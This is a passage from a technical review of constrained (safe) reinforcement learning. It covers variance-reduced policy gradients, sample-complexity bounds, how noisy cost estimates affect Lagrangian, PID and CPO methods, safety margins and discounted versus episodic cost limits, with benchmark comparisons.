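Ordinary momentum also averages past gradients, but doesn't correct them for the change in policy. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) explains that this lowers the variance but introduces bias from outdated gradients. STORM's errors average to zero over many runs, but within one run an error persists for about $1/\alpha$ updates. The paper's description of STORM's estimate as unbiased given the current parameters is therefore too strong, because those parameters depend on past noise.

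Suppose each update in the toy problem uses ten episodes with $\alpha = 0.05$, and the expected cost is near 25 and falls by 0.1 per update. Ordinary momentum reduces the standard deviation of the gradient from 11.0 to 1.8, but its estimate lags 19 updates behind and is therefore 1.8 too large on average. STORM has about the same standard deviation and no lag. But if the cost falls by 1 per update, STORM's standard deviation rises to about 14, which is worse than using ten fresh episodes alone.

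A running estimate is also useful when costs are rare. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 30 episodes per update, it draws on roughly 600 episodes, which at a rate of 1% would contain about six catastrophes. If a batch contains no catastrophes and there is no baseline, both new terms in the formula are zero, so the old estimate only shrinks by 5%. The agent keeps some information about the danger, but it can't correct that information until the next catastrophe.

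### Number of episodes needed

Theorists compare these methods by how many episodes each needs to guarantee an approximately stationary policy, meaning one with $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 \le \epsilon^2$. The results apply to maximising reward without constraints.

| Method | Order of episodes | Increase when $\epsilon$ shrinks tenfold | Large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh gradients | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 times | Not required |
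| SVRPG | $\epsilon^{-10/3}$ | 2,154 times | At every snapshot |
| SRVRPG | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 times | At every restart |
| STORM-PG | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 times | Once, at the start |

Like STORM-PG, SRVRPG corrects the previous gradient estimate, but it doesn't gradually reduce the weight of old errors, so it has to restart periodically from a large batch. *PAGE-PG* (2022) calls this alternation between large and small batches a major drawback of SVRPG and SRVRPG.

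All these results assume bounded rewards, bounded scores with bounded derivatives, and gradient estimates with finite variance. The three methods that reuse gradients also need the bound on the variance of the weights. Papini and colleagues originally proved no better rate for SVRPG than for fresh gradients. Xu and colleagues improved the rate by using that bound to justify smaller batches between snapshots. Their snapshot batches grow as $\epsilon^{-2}$, the batches between snapshots as $\epsilon^{-4/3}$, and the number of updates per snapshot as $\epsilon^{-2/3}$.

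According to Yuan and colleagues, $\epsilon^{-3}$ matches the lower bound for general smooth non-convex problems, so a better rate would require further assumptions. But the rates omit constants that depend on the horizon and on $W$, which may be very large for episodes of 1,000 steps.

Stationarity is also a weak guarantee of safety. A robot that takes the risky action at nearly every step of the toy problem has a cost of almost 1,000, yet its cost gradient, $Tp(1-p)$, is close to zero.

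### Adding a constraint

*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applies recursive momentum to constrained problems. Its algorithm, VR-PDPG, covers objectives and constraints that are concave functions of the occupancy, the discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. In a standard CMDP, both are linear in the occupancy. The discounted cost, for example, is the sum of each pair's cost times its occupancy.

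At each update the agent runs one episode and uses it to refresh three recursive estimates: the occupancy, the reward gradient $v^R_t$ and the cost gradient $v^C_t$. Each has the STORM form, with a whole-trajectory weight. For a standard CMDP the policy then moves a fixed distance $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{v^R_t - \nu_t v^C_t}{\lVert v^R_t - \nu_t v^C_t\rVert}.$$

The fixed distance prevents a large gradient from producing a large step, which could make the weights extreme. The multiplier update uses the cost computed from the occupancy estimate, so variance reduction applies to both the cost and its gradient.

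The agent updates its estimates of $g$ and $b$ separately, and only then combines them using the multiplier $\nu$. A single running estimate of $g - \nu b$ could also have the right mean if the agent computed the old gradient with the old multiplier, but every change in $\nu$ would add the noise of a fresh cost gradient, multiplied by that change. Separate estimates avoid this added noise, much as separate critics avoid errors when $\nu$ changes.

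After $K$ updates, the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation are both of order $K^{-1/4}$. Episodes need only about $\log K$ steps, because discounting makes later steps negligible. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a million updates, the formula gives 687 steps. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate is not comparable with the $\epsilon^{-3}$ above, which is for finding a stationary policy rather than the best possible one.

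The proof assumes finitely many states, a policy class that can represent every policy, and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin. Ying and colleagues also show that slightly tightening the limit can bring the average violation to zero without worsening the rate. However, their measure adds up the violations across all updates and then counts a negative total as zero, so a very safe policy at one update can offset a dangerous one at another.

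### Comparison with natural-gradient methods

The $\epsilon^{-4}$ rate is no longer the best for CMDPs. Mondal and Aggarwal, in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, prove a rate of $(1-\gamma)^{-7}\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their method uses the natural gradient, which rescales the policy gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The lower bound is $(1-\gamma)^{-5}\epsilon^{-2}$, so the dependence on $\epsilon$ is optimal, but the two bounds differ by a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

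The algorithm holds the policy fixed while an inner loop estimates the natural gradient from many samples, using momentum to speed up the calculation. Because the policy is fixed, the loop needs no importance weights. The algorithm doesn't carry gradients from one policy to the next. Noise does less damage than bias here because the bias of the natural-gradient estimate enters the error bound directly, while its variance enters only through a squared term multiplied by the learning rate. The result assumes that every parameter direction affects the policy. If the policy class is too limited to fit the problem, an error remains that more data cannot remove.

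Both guarantees apply to an average over all the policies in a training run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that using such a guarantee means storing every policy and picking one at random, and that the chosen policy may violate the limit badly. In their two-action example, the policy of a standard natural-gradient method oscillates without converging.

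Guarantees for the final policy tend to require more data. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) obtains a sample complexity of $\epsilon^{-4}$ for policy classes that can represent every policy. Lu and colleagues count gradient evaluations instead of samples, and reach $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ with a single loop and $\epsilon^{-2}$ with an inner loop that nearly solves the problem for each multiplier.

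For undiscounted episodic cost, the strongest results come from methods that estimate transition probabilities instead of policy gradients. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, $|S||A|T^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the policy may exceed the cost limit by $\epsilon$. This matches the lower bound for problems without constraints. Allowing no violation raises the number to $|S||A|T^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. For $T = 1{,}000$, a limit of 25 and a lowest cost of zero, the second expression is 1,600 times the first.

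The same distinction appears under discounting. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives bounds for learning with a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. With $k$ constraints, the bound is $k|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ if small violations are acceptable and $k^3|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if they are not. None of these tabular bounds applies directly to a robot with continuous sensor readings.

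### Results in practice

Papini and colleagues tested SVRPG on three simulated tasks without constraints, with ten runs each. It learned faster than a plain method that used ten fresh episodes per update, both at balancing a pole and, with normalised weights, at controlling a swimming robot. On Half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, SVRPG also improved on a method that already had a learned baseline, so the two kinds of variance reduction can work together. Papini and colleagues did not test the plain method with larger batches, which might have narrowed the gap.

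The constrained experiments by Ying and colleagues are much smaller. An agent crosses grids of 8 by 8 and 20 by 20 cells, in runs of 10,000 episodes, while keeping its occupancy close to that of a reference path. VR-PDPG learned faster and earned more reward than the same algorithm with $\alpha = 1$. Averaging 100 fresh trajectories per update did slightly better, but used 100 times as many samples. On the larger grid, the results are averages over the best 12 of 60 parameter settings, so they overstate how well a typical setting performs. The constraint measures how closely the agent imitates a path, not harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare or delayed safety costs.

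Standard deep safe reinforcement learning software relies on critics and large batches instead. The Safety-Gymnasium experiments, for example, use GAE and 20,000 steps per update. One likely reason is that a good critic leaves less noise for old gradients to remove. In the toy problem, an exact critic with $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces the per-episode standard deviation from 34.8 to 5.2, so 20 episodes give a standard error of 1.2. Real critics are less accurate, but they need no trajectory weights. The agent also needs a reasonably large batch to measure its episodic cost against the limit, whatever gradient method it uses.

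Policy updates in deep reinforcement learning are also too large for whole-trajectory weights. If a trust region permits an average KL divergence of 0.01 per time step, the divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions can reach 10 over 1,000 time steps. The mean squared weight is then at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which makes the old gradient useless. Keeping the mean squared weight below 2 would require a divergence of less than 0.0007 per time step. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the update size, each update would have to be nearly four times smaller.

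## What noisy cost estimates do to the constraint

Even with baselines, critics or reused gradients, an agent's estimates of its cost and cost gradient contain errors. Lagrangian methods accumulate the errors in measured cost over many updates, while trust-region methods respond fully to the errors in each batch. The noise can shift the policy's average cost, make it oscillate, or keep the policy from meeting the cost limit.

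### Errors in the multiplier

After each batch $k$, a Lagrangian method adds $\alpha(\hat J_k - d)$ to the multiplier $\nu$, where $\hat J_k$ is the mean cost of the episodes in the batch, and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose episodic cost has a standard deviation of 30. The mean of 30 episodes then has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. If the policy's true cost is 25, about a third of batches will give a measured cost below 19.5 or above 30.5.

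Each error stays in $\nu$ until later updates cancel it. If the true cost stayed at 25, the accumulated error after $K$ updates would have a standard deviation of $5.5\,\alpha\sqrt{K}$. For $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 0.55 after 100 updates and 1.0 after the 333 updates of a Safety Gym run.

In practice the policy's reaction limits the drift, because a multiplier that is too high lowers the cost, which then brings the multiplier down. Suppose that the policy adapts fully within one update and that each unit increase in $\nu$ lowers its cost by 10. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the multiplier then varies around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the true cost varies with a standard deviation of 1.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviations are 0.55 and 5.5. At this rate each update cancels the whole measured excess, so the true cost is off by the full error in the last estimate.

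Clipping $\nu$ at zero biases it upward. When the true cost is under the limit, the right multiplier is zero. A batch that overestimates the cost can raise $\nu$ above zero, but one that underestimates it cannot push $\nu$ below zero, so the errors no longer cancel. The table gives the long-run average of $\nu$ for a policy with a fixed true cost, assuming normally distributed estimation errors and $\alpha = 0.01$.

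| True cost (limit 25) | $\nu$ without noise | Average $\nu$ with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.12 |

These averages grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The unwanted penalty is negligible for a policy well under the limit, but near the limit it has much the same effect as lowering the limit slightly.

The small learning rate also keeps the multiplier from jumping. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact best multiplier for a fixed policy is zero if the policy's cost is under the limit and the largest allowed value if its cost is over, however small the difference. If the multiplier were set this way from each batch's cost estimate, with a standard error of 5.5, a policy with a true cost of 24 would receive the maximum penalty in 43% of batches.

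### Delay and oscillation

The policy needs many updates to respond to a change in the multiplier $\nu$, and this delay causes oscillation even without noise. While cost is above the limit, $\nu$ keeps rising. When cost returns to the limit, $\nu$ is at its highest, so cost continues to fall. The multiplier then declines until it is too low, and cost rises above the limit again.

For example, suppose that the right value of the multiplier $\nu$ is 2 and that each unit above 2 lowers cost by 1 per update. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a policy that starts with a cost of 35 and $\nu = 2$ reaches the limit after about 16 updates. By then $\nu$ is close to 3, so cost keeps falling to about 15 before it rises again. The full cycle takes $2\pi/\sqrt{0.01} \approx 63$ updates, and in this simple model it never dies out.

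Achiam and colleagues observed the effect of delay in Ant-Circle, using a Lagrangian method with the same trust-region updates as CPO. The policy roughly satisfied the constraint until about update 350, when the robot learned to run. Its cost then jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at $\nu = 1{,}000$ kept the simpler Point robots safe but could greatly reduce their reward. The multiplier may also have fallen from a high starting value by the time a robot learns a dangerous skill.

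### PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020 to treat the multiplier as the output of a PID controller, the device that keeps ovens and cruise controls at a set value. With $\Delta_k = \hat J_k - d$, the multiplier is

$$\nu_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max(0,\ \hat J_k - \hat J_{k-1})\bigr), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k).$$

The integral term $I_k$ adds up past violations, and on its own it is the ordinary multiplier with $\alpha = K_I$. It removes any lasting gap between cost and limit, but it reacts late. The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, raises the penalty while cost is increasing, even if cost is under the limit.

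In the example above, adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.2$ stops the cycling. Cost falls from 35 to a low of about 23.6, then settles at the limit. But the proportional term also passes each batch's error straight into the multiplier. With a standard error of 5.5, it moves $\nu$ by about 1.1 from batch to batch, while the integral term moves it by 0.055.

The derivative term is the most sensitive to noise because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another. The difference between cost estimates from two independent batches has a standard error of $5.5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.7$, while the true cost may change by only 1 between updates. The derivative term also keeps only increases, which biases it upward. Even if the true cost is constant, the positive part of the difference averages 3.1 per update, and the controller responds as if cost were rising by that amount on average. The integral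 term can offset this average, but not the fluctuations between updates.

Smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay. If the controller uses a running average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.1, the standard error of the change from one update to the next falls from 7.7 to 0.56. However, the running average lags about nine updates behind a steady trend, so the derivative term loses some of the early warning it is meant to provide.

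The results for PID control are good but depend on tuning. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act on first-person camera images, Yu and colleagues compared archived results for PPO with a plain multiplier and with a PID multiplier. The PID version earned more reward in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty. Its average cost stayed within the limit in nine of them and exceeded it by at most 5% in the rest. The plain version exceeded the limit in 15, once by 95%.

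*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) criticises PID control as hard to apply because it is sensitive to its three weights. The paper's method adds to the objective a penalty on the squared constraint violation. The gradient of this penalty increases the effective multiplier in proportion to the estimated violation, so it works like a proportional term. The paper also shows that near the solution the remaining violation is roughly the error in the multiplier divided by the penalty weight. With a weight of 0.1, a multiplier 0.5 too low leaves cost about 5 over the limit. A larger weight reduces this violation but lets more noise from the cost estimates into the effective multiplier.

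Yu and colleagues drop the gradual update and solve for a new multiplier after every batch. They add a quadratic penalty on $\nu$, which makes the multiplier rise smoothly instead of jumping to its maximum. They also compare the limit with the sum of two averages, the ordinary mean cost and a mean cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised reward. The cost penalty can therefore start before the policy reaches the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start when that cost reached half the limit.

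On the simulated robot Ant, the measured cost exceeded the limit in 6.7% of updates with the new method and 38.7% with a plain multiplier. The new method's multiplier changed more than eleven times as much per update on average, so a steady multiplier does not indicate a steady cost. Starting early explains only part of the gain, since a variant with a fixed early start exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates.

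Some designers avoid the feedback problem by fixing the multiplier for each task. Tetteh and Fleming chose this after one run on Ant in which an adaptive multiplier reached a return of 2,715 during training, but the final policy scored $-628$. Fixed multipliers averaged 2,656 over three runs. However, fixing the multiplier requires searching for the right penalty, which constraints were meant to avoid.

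### The CPO step

CPO does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next. It uses each batch to estimate the reward gradient $g$, the cost gradient $b$ and the current cost, then solves for the change in parameters $x = \theta - \theta_k$:

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction of parameter space, and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region. The allowed steps form an ellipsoid, and the cost constraint cuts it with a flat plane. The solution has the form

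$$x = \frac{1}{\omega}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b),$$

where $\omega$ is the price of moving away from the current policy and $\nu$ is the price of cost. With one constraint, a closed formula gives both prices. What happens next depends on where the plane lies:

1. If every step in the ellipsoid meets the limit, $\nu$ is zero and the policy takes the best step for reward.
2. If the plane cuts through the ellipsoid, the policy takes the best step for reward on the permitted side.
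3. If no step in the ellipsoid meets the limit, the policy ignores reward and takes the recovery step, which lowers cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Finally, a line search shortens the proposed step until the surrogates computed from the batch satisfy the constraints. The line search is needed because the linear and quadratic formulas are only approximations.

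An error in the measured cost shifts CPO's constraint plane. Suppose the true cost is exactly at the limit of 25. If the batch gives 30.5, CPO tries to lower cost by 5.5 and may switch to a recovery step. If the batch gives 19.5, it accepts a step that raises cost by 5.5. These errors don't accumulate as they do in a Lagrange multiplier, but nothing averages them out before they affect the policy.

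### Overlong gradients

Errors in the cost gradient do more lasting damage. The estimate $\hat b$ is right on average, but noise makes its expected squared length too large by the total variance of its entries. CPO uses this length to calculate how far the policy must move to lower cost by a given amount. If it plans a change along $\hat b$, the fraction that actually occurs is typically

$$\frac{b^{\top}\hat b}{\lVert\hat b\rVert^2} \approx \frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2 + \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(\hat b_i)}.$$

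In the earlier example, the true gradient has length 1, and the estimate for each of the 4,000 parameters has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The total noise variance is 10, so cost changes by only one eleventh of the planned amount. A batch four times as large would raise that fraction to two sevenths.

The error can also stop CPO from recovering when it should. Suppose the trust region is a sphere of radius 1 and the policy's cost is 2 over the limit. No step can lower cost by more than 1, so CPO should take a recovery step. With the noisy gradient, however, it calculates that it could lower cost by 3.3. It therefore aims for a reduction of exactly 2 and uses the rest of the step to increase reward. The cost-reducing part of the step lowers cost by only 0.18. If the reward gradient is exact and at 60 degrees to the true cost gradient, the reward part adds 0.37, so cost rises by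 0.19 overall.

The line search does not detect this mistake because it evaluates the step on the same batch. The surrogate contains the same noise as $\hat b$, so the planned reduction appears to hold. The error would show up in the next batch, but CPO would then compute its next step the same way from a new noisy gradient.

CPO uses $\hat b^{\top}H^{-1}\hat b$ instead of the squared length. The noise in the gradient comes from scores multiplied by noisy advantages. If the size of the advantages is unrelated to the scores, the covariance of this noise is proportional to $H$, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives every parameter direction the same share of noise. The noise then inflates $\hat b^{\top}H^{-1}\hat b$ on average by an amount proportional to the number of parameters and inversely proportional to the number of samples. CPO usually computes $H^{-1}\hat b$ only approximately, which may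 limit this excess.

A Lagrangian method can compensate for a gradient of the wrong magnitude. If the penalty lowers cost less than it should, the measured cost stays above the limit and $\nu$ keeps rising until the penalty is strong enough. This feedback is slow, but it relies on observed costs rather than predicted ones.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to speed up a Lagrangian method with information about the gradient's length. The shortest step back to the limit has length $(J_C - d)/\lVert b\rVert$. While the policy is over the limit, CSPO therefore increases its multiplier by an amount proportional to

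$$\frac{J_C - d}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

The correction gets weaker as cost becomes more sensitive to the parameters. Noise in the gradient makes the denominator too large, which in the example above would shrink the correction to about one eleventh of its proper size. Belouadah and colleagues clip the weight and smooth it over several updates, which steadies the correction but doesn't remove the bias. The ordinary multiplier keeps rising in the meantime, so the bias will probably slow recovery rather than cause a permanent violation.

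### Benchmark results

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods on the 18 Safety Gym environments, using three runs per environment. They divided each algorithm's excess cost over the limit of 25 by the excess cost of PPO, which ignores the limit, and scaled returns in the same way.

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
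| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to satisfying the constraint but lost most of the reward. CPO kept much of the reward but removed less than half of the violation. On the four-legged Doggo, its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's. These results contradicted Achiam and colleagues, who had found CPO better than a Lagrangian method at enforcing constraints.

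Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO but did not establish which ones. Overlong gradients are a plausible candidate. The new policy networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, while the 2017 networks had layers of 64 and 32, so the new ones had 32 times as many weights between the hidden layers. The batches for Point and Car contained only 30 episodes. Ray and colleagues also left out the learned cost shaping that had given the original CPO a safety margin. TRPO-Lagrangian succeeded with a trust region too, which suggests that the trust region was not the main problem.

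Later comparisons disagree about which method is safer. On a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost limit of 25, Dai and colleagues found that CPO had an average cost of 89, while a plain Lagrangian method and PID control had costs of 22 and 25. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found the opposite on PointGoal1, a version of the same task in Safety-Gymnasium. CPO had a cost of 19 but a return of only 2.9, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 47 and a return of 25.7, and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 55 and a return of 10.2.

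Two recent evaluations of PPO-Lagrangian differ even more. On the running robot HalfCheetah, with a cost limit of 25, Yu and colleagues report an average cost of 19, while Tetteh and Fleming report 548, although the returns are similar. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps and then tested the policy without the usual randomness in its actions. HalfCheetah incurs a cost at every step above a speed threshold, so a policy that stays near the threshold by varying its actions could exceed it almost constantly once the variation stops. This may explain the higher cost. A method's ranking depends heavily on its settings and on how researchers measure cost.

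### Safety margins

Since cost estimates are never exact, a designer can aim below the real limit. CPO's original margin came from cost shaping, which added a learned probability of danger to the cost. This addition is never negative, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost under the limit also keeps the real cost under it. The margin varies with behaviour and almost disappears when a policy stays far from danger. Achiam and colleagues found that shaping almost fully made up for CPO's approximation errors, though CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without it.

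A confidence margin is simpler. With a standard error of 5.5, a one-sided 95% margin is $1.645 \times 5.5 \approx 9$, so the algorithm aims for a measured cost of 16 instead of 25. A policy with a true cost of 25 would then meet this target in 5% of batches. Larger batches allow a smaller margin, so the target rises to 20.5 with 120 episodes and 22.7 with 480.

This margin applies to a single check. Over 333 updates, a policy with a true cost of 25 would pass about 17 times. The target would have to be about 5 for a 95% chance that it never passes. The calculation also assumes that errors in the mean are roughly normal, which is doubtful when a few episodes with very high cost dominate the mean.

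*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on constraint violation over a whole training run. Its method, RSGF-RL, looks for a step close to the reward gradient that satisfies a constraint on estimated cost, with a penalty on long steps. If the first policy is safe, the violation stays below a margin $\bar c$ with high probability. This margin consists of sampling error, which shrinks as the number of episodes grows, and bias in the estimates of cost and its gradient, which does not. Tightening the limit by $\bar c$ gives a policy that meets the original limit with high probability.

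The guarantee needs far more data than a normal batch provides. To keep the sampling error in cost below $\epsilon$, the theorem requires at least

$$N = \frac{2B^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes per update, where $B$ bounds the difference between an episode's cost and the limit, and $\bar\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure at each update. For Safety Gym, $B = 975$. With $\epsilon = 5$ and a 5% total chance of failure over 333 updates, this gives about 775,000 episodes per update, and the gradient needs even more. The theorem has to allow for any distribution of cost between 0 and 1,000, so it greatly overstates the need in ordinary cases. Mestres and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with this method, using estimates that do not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

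### Constraints on the spread of cost

A confidence margin protects the average cost of a policy, so individual episodes may still far exceed the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of such episodes. Cantelli's inequality states that for any distribution with mean $J_C < d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\Pr(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d - J_C)^2}.$$

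Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the constraint

$$J_C + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; d.$$

If at most 2% of episodes may exceed the limit, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. A policy with a standard deviation of 30 could never satisfy this with a limit of 25. Collecting more episodes would not help, because $\sigma$ measures real differences between episodes.

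To lower $\sigma$, the algorithm needs the gradient of the mean squared cost. Without discounting, the square of an episode's cost can be written as a sum over steps:

$$C^2 = \sum_t \bigl(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t c_t\bigr),$$

where $y_t$ is the cost so far. The first unsafe step in an episode adds 1 to this sum, and the twenty-fifth adds $1 + 2 \times 24 = 49$. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to become careful when an episode is already going badly. It also needs $y_t$ as an extra input to know when that is. The resulting algorithm, Canary, otherwise follows CPO's trust-region method.

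The alternative, counting the episodes over the limit, gives a very noisy constraint. If 2% of episodes exceed the limit, a batch of 30 contains 0.6 of them on average. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of this count grows as $1/p$, where $p$ is the violation rate. For Canary's constraint it grows as $1/f$, where $f$ is the fraction of episodes with any cost at all. Canary's advantage is large when most episodes have some cost, but it disappears for rare catastrophes because $f$ is then small too.

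Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks with 30 runs each, allowing 2% of episodes to exceed the limit. CPO constrained the number of episodes over the limit, and CVaR-CPO the average cost of the worst episodes.

| Task and limit | Canary: over limit | Canary: return | CPO: over limit | CPO: return | CVaR-CPO: over limit | CVaR-CPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | 0.2% | 81 | 3.0% | 203 | 3.8% | 123 |
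| PointGoal, 100 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 1.5% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | 1.6% | 0.67 | 4.1% | 0.96 | 2.0% | 0.93 |

Canary was the only method whose average rate was below 2% on EcoAnt, but its return there was 40% of CPO's. Some of this safety came from the inequality being loose. Every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal was violating Canary's own constraint at the end, but most stayed under the 2% rate that the constraint was meant to ensure. The theoretical bound on violations also doesn't account for errors in the estimated moments and advantages.

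The results also show that assuming normally distributed costs can greatly underestimate how often episodes exceed the limit. On EcoAnt, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. Under a normal distribution, about one episode in a billion would exceed it, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

### Noise in the estimate and spread between episodes

A standard error of 5.5 measures uncertainty about a policy's mean cost, and observing four times as many episodes would halve it. The standard deviation of 30 measures how much the cost varies between episodes of the same policy, so reducing it requires a different policy rather than more episodes.

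Tetteh and Fleming measured this spread by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the cost of the worst ten. They made the policy's actions deterministic, so the differences between episodes came from the randomly generated layouts. On PointGoal1, CPO met the limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. Those ten accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost, while the other 90 averaged less than 6.

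The standard deviation must also be at least a third of the gap between the worst-tenth average and the mean, which gives a lower bound of 40 for CPO on PointGoal1. On the harder PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian, a method that reuses stored experience, had a mean of 55 and a worst-tenth average of 475, so its standard deviation was at least 140. With 30 episodes per batch, the standard error of the mean would be at least 25, as large as the limit, so a wide spread between episodes also makes the mean much harder to estimate.

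A stricter constraint did not solve the problem in navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a task with buttons and moving obstacles. One gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, and another learned the distribution of future cost in each state. As the penalties became stronger, some policies gave up the task without becoming safe. The return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the worst-tenth average cost stayed above about 130.

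In locomotion, by contrast, a method that penalises the highest predicted costs kept returns high on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant while the worst tenth of episodes averaged a cost of 1 or less. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that costs in the worst episodes can be controlled when safe episodes with high returns are common. In navigation, such episodes may be rare because hazards lie so close to the useful routes. In a PointGoal1 test with one run per setting, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 with one hazard to 397 with sixteen, against a limit of 25.

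## How discounting changes which policies are allowed

Even an agent that knew its expected costs exactly could satisfy a discounted limit and break the episodic one. Let $\bar c_t$ be the expected cost at step $t$ under some policy. Its episodic and discounted costs are

$$J_{\text{ep}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bar c_t, \qquad J_\gamma = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\bar c_t.$$

Changing the limit can correct for the difference in size between the two sums, but not for the timing of the costs.

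### Converting the limit

Suppose the expected cost is the same at every step, $\bar c_t = d/T$, so that the policy just meets an episodic limit $d$. To find its discounted cost, let $W = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$. Subtracting $\gamma W$ from $W$ cancels everything except $1 - \gamma^T$, so $W = (1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. The discounted limit that matches $d$ is therefore

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

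Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, derive this formula by explicitly assuming that costs occur uniformly over the episode. In long episodes $\gamma^T$ is usually tiny, so the limit is roughly the cost rate divided by $1-\gamma$. They allow one unsafe step in ten, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ their discounted limit is $0.1/0.01 = 10$.

For Safety Gym's cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the formula gives a discounted cost limit of 2.5. If a designer limited the discounted cost to 25 instead, a policy could incur a steady cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode.

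Most recent papers convert the limit this way. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) set theirs to $0.025/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2.5, in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) use the full formula in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* to convert episodic limits of 10 and 25 into 1 and 2.5. They call the result "a scale calibration" and warn that comparing discounted cost estimates does not show that a policy meets the undiscounted limit.

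Published settings can leave it unclear whether a cost limit applies to discounted or undiscounted costs. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) state that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost, and they list a limit of 25 alongside $\gamma = 0.99$. Their formula for the sampled cost includes the discount weights. However, their CPO runs without a safety margin ended at about 27 per episode, rather than the 250 expected if the limit applied to discounted costs. This suggests that the code compared undiscounted costs with 25.

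*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts Safety-Gymnasium's limit $d$ into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$. For $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.25, ten times the average of 0.025 per step that the benchmark allows. The conversion treats 25 as if it were already a discounted limit.

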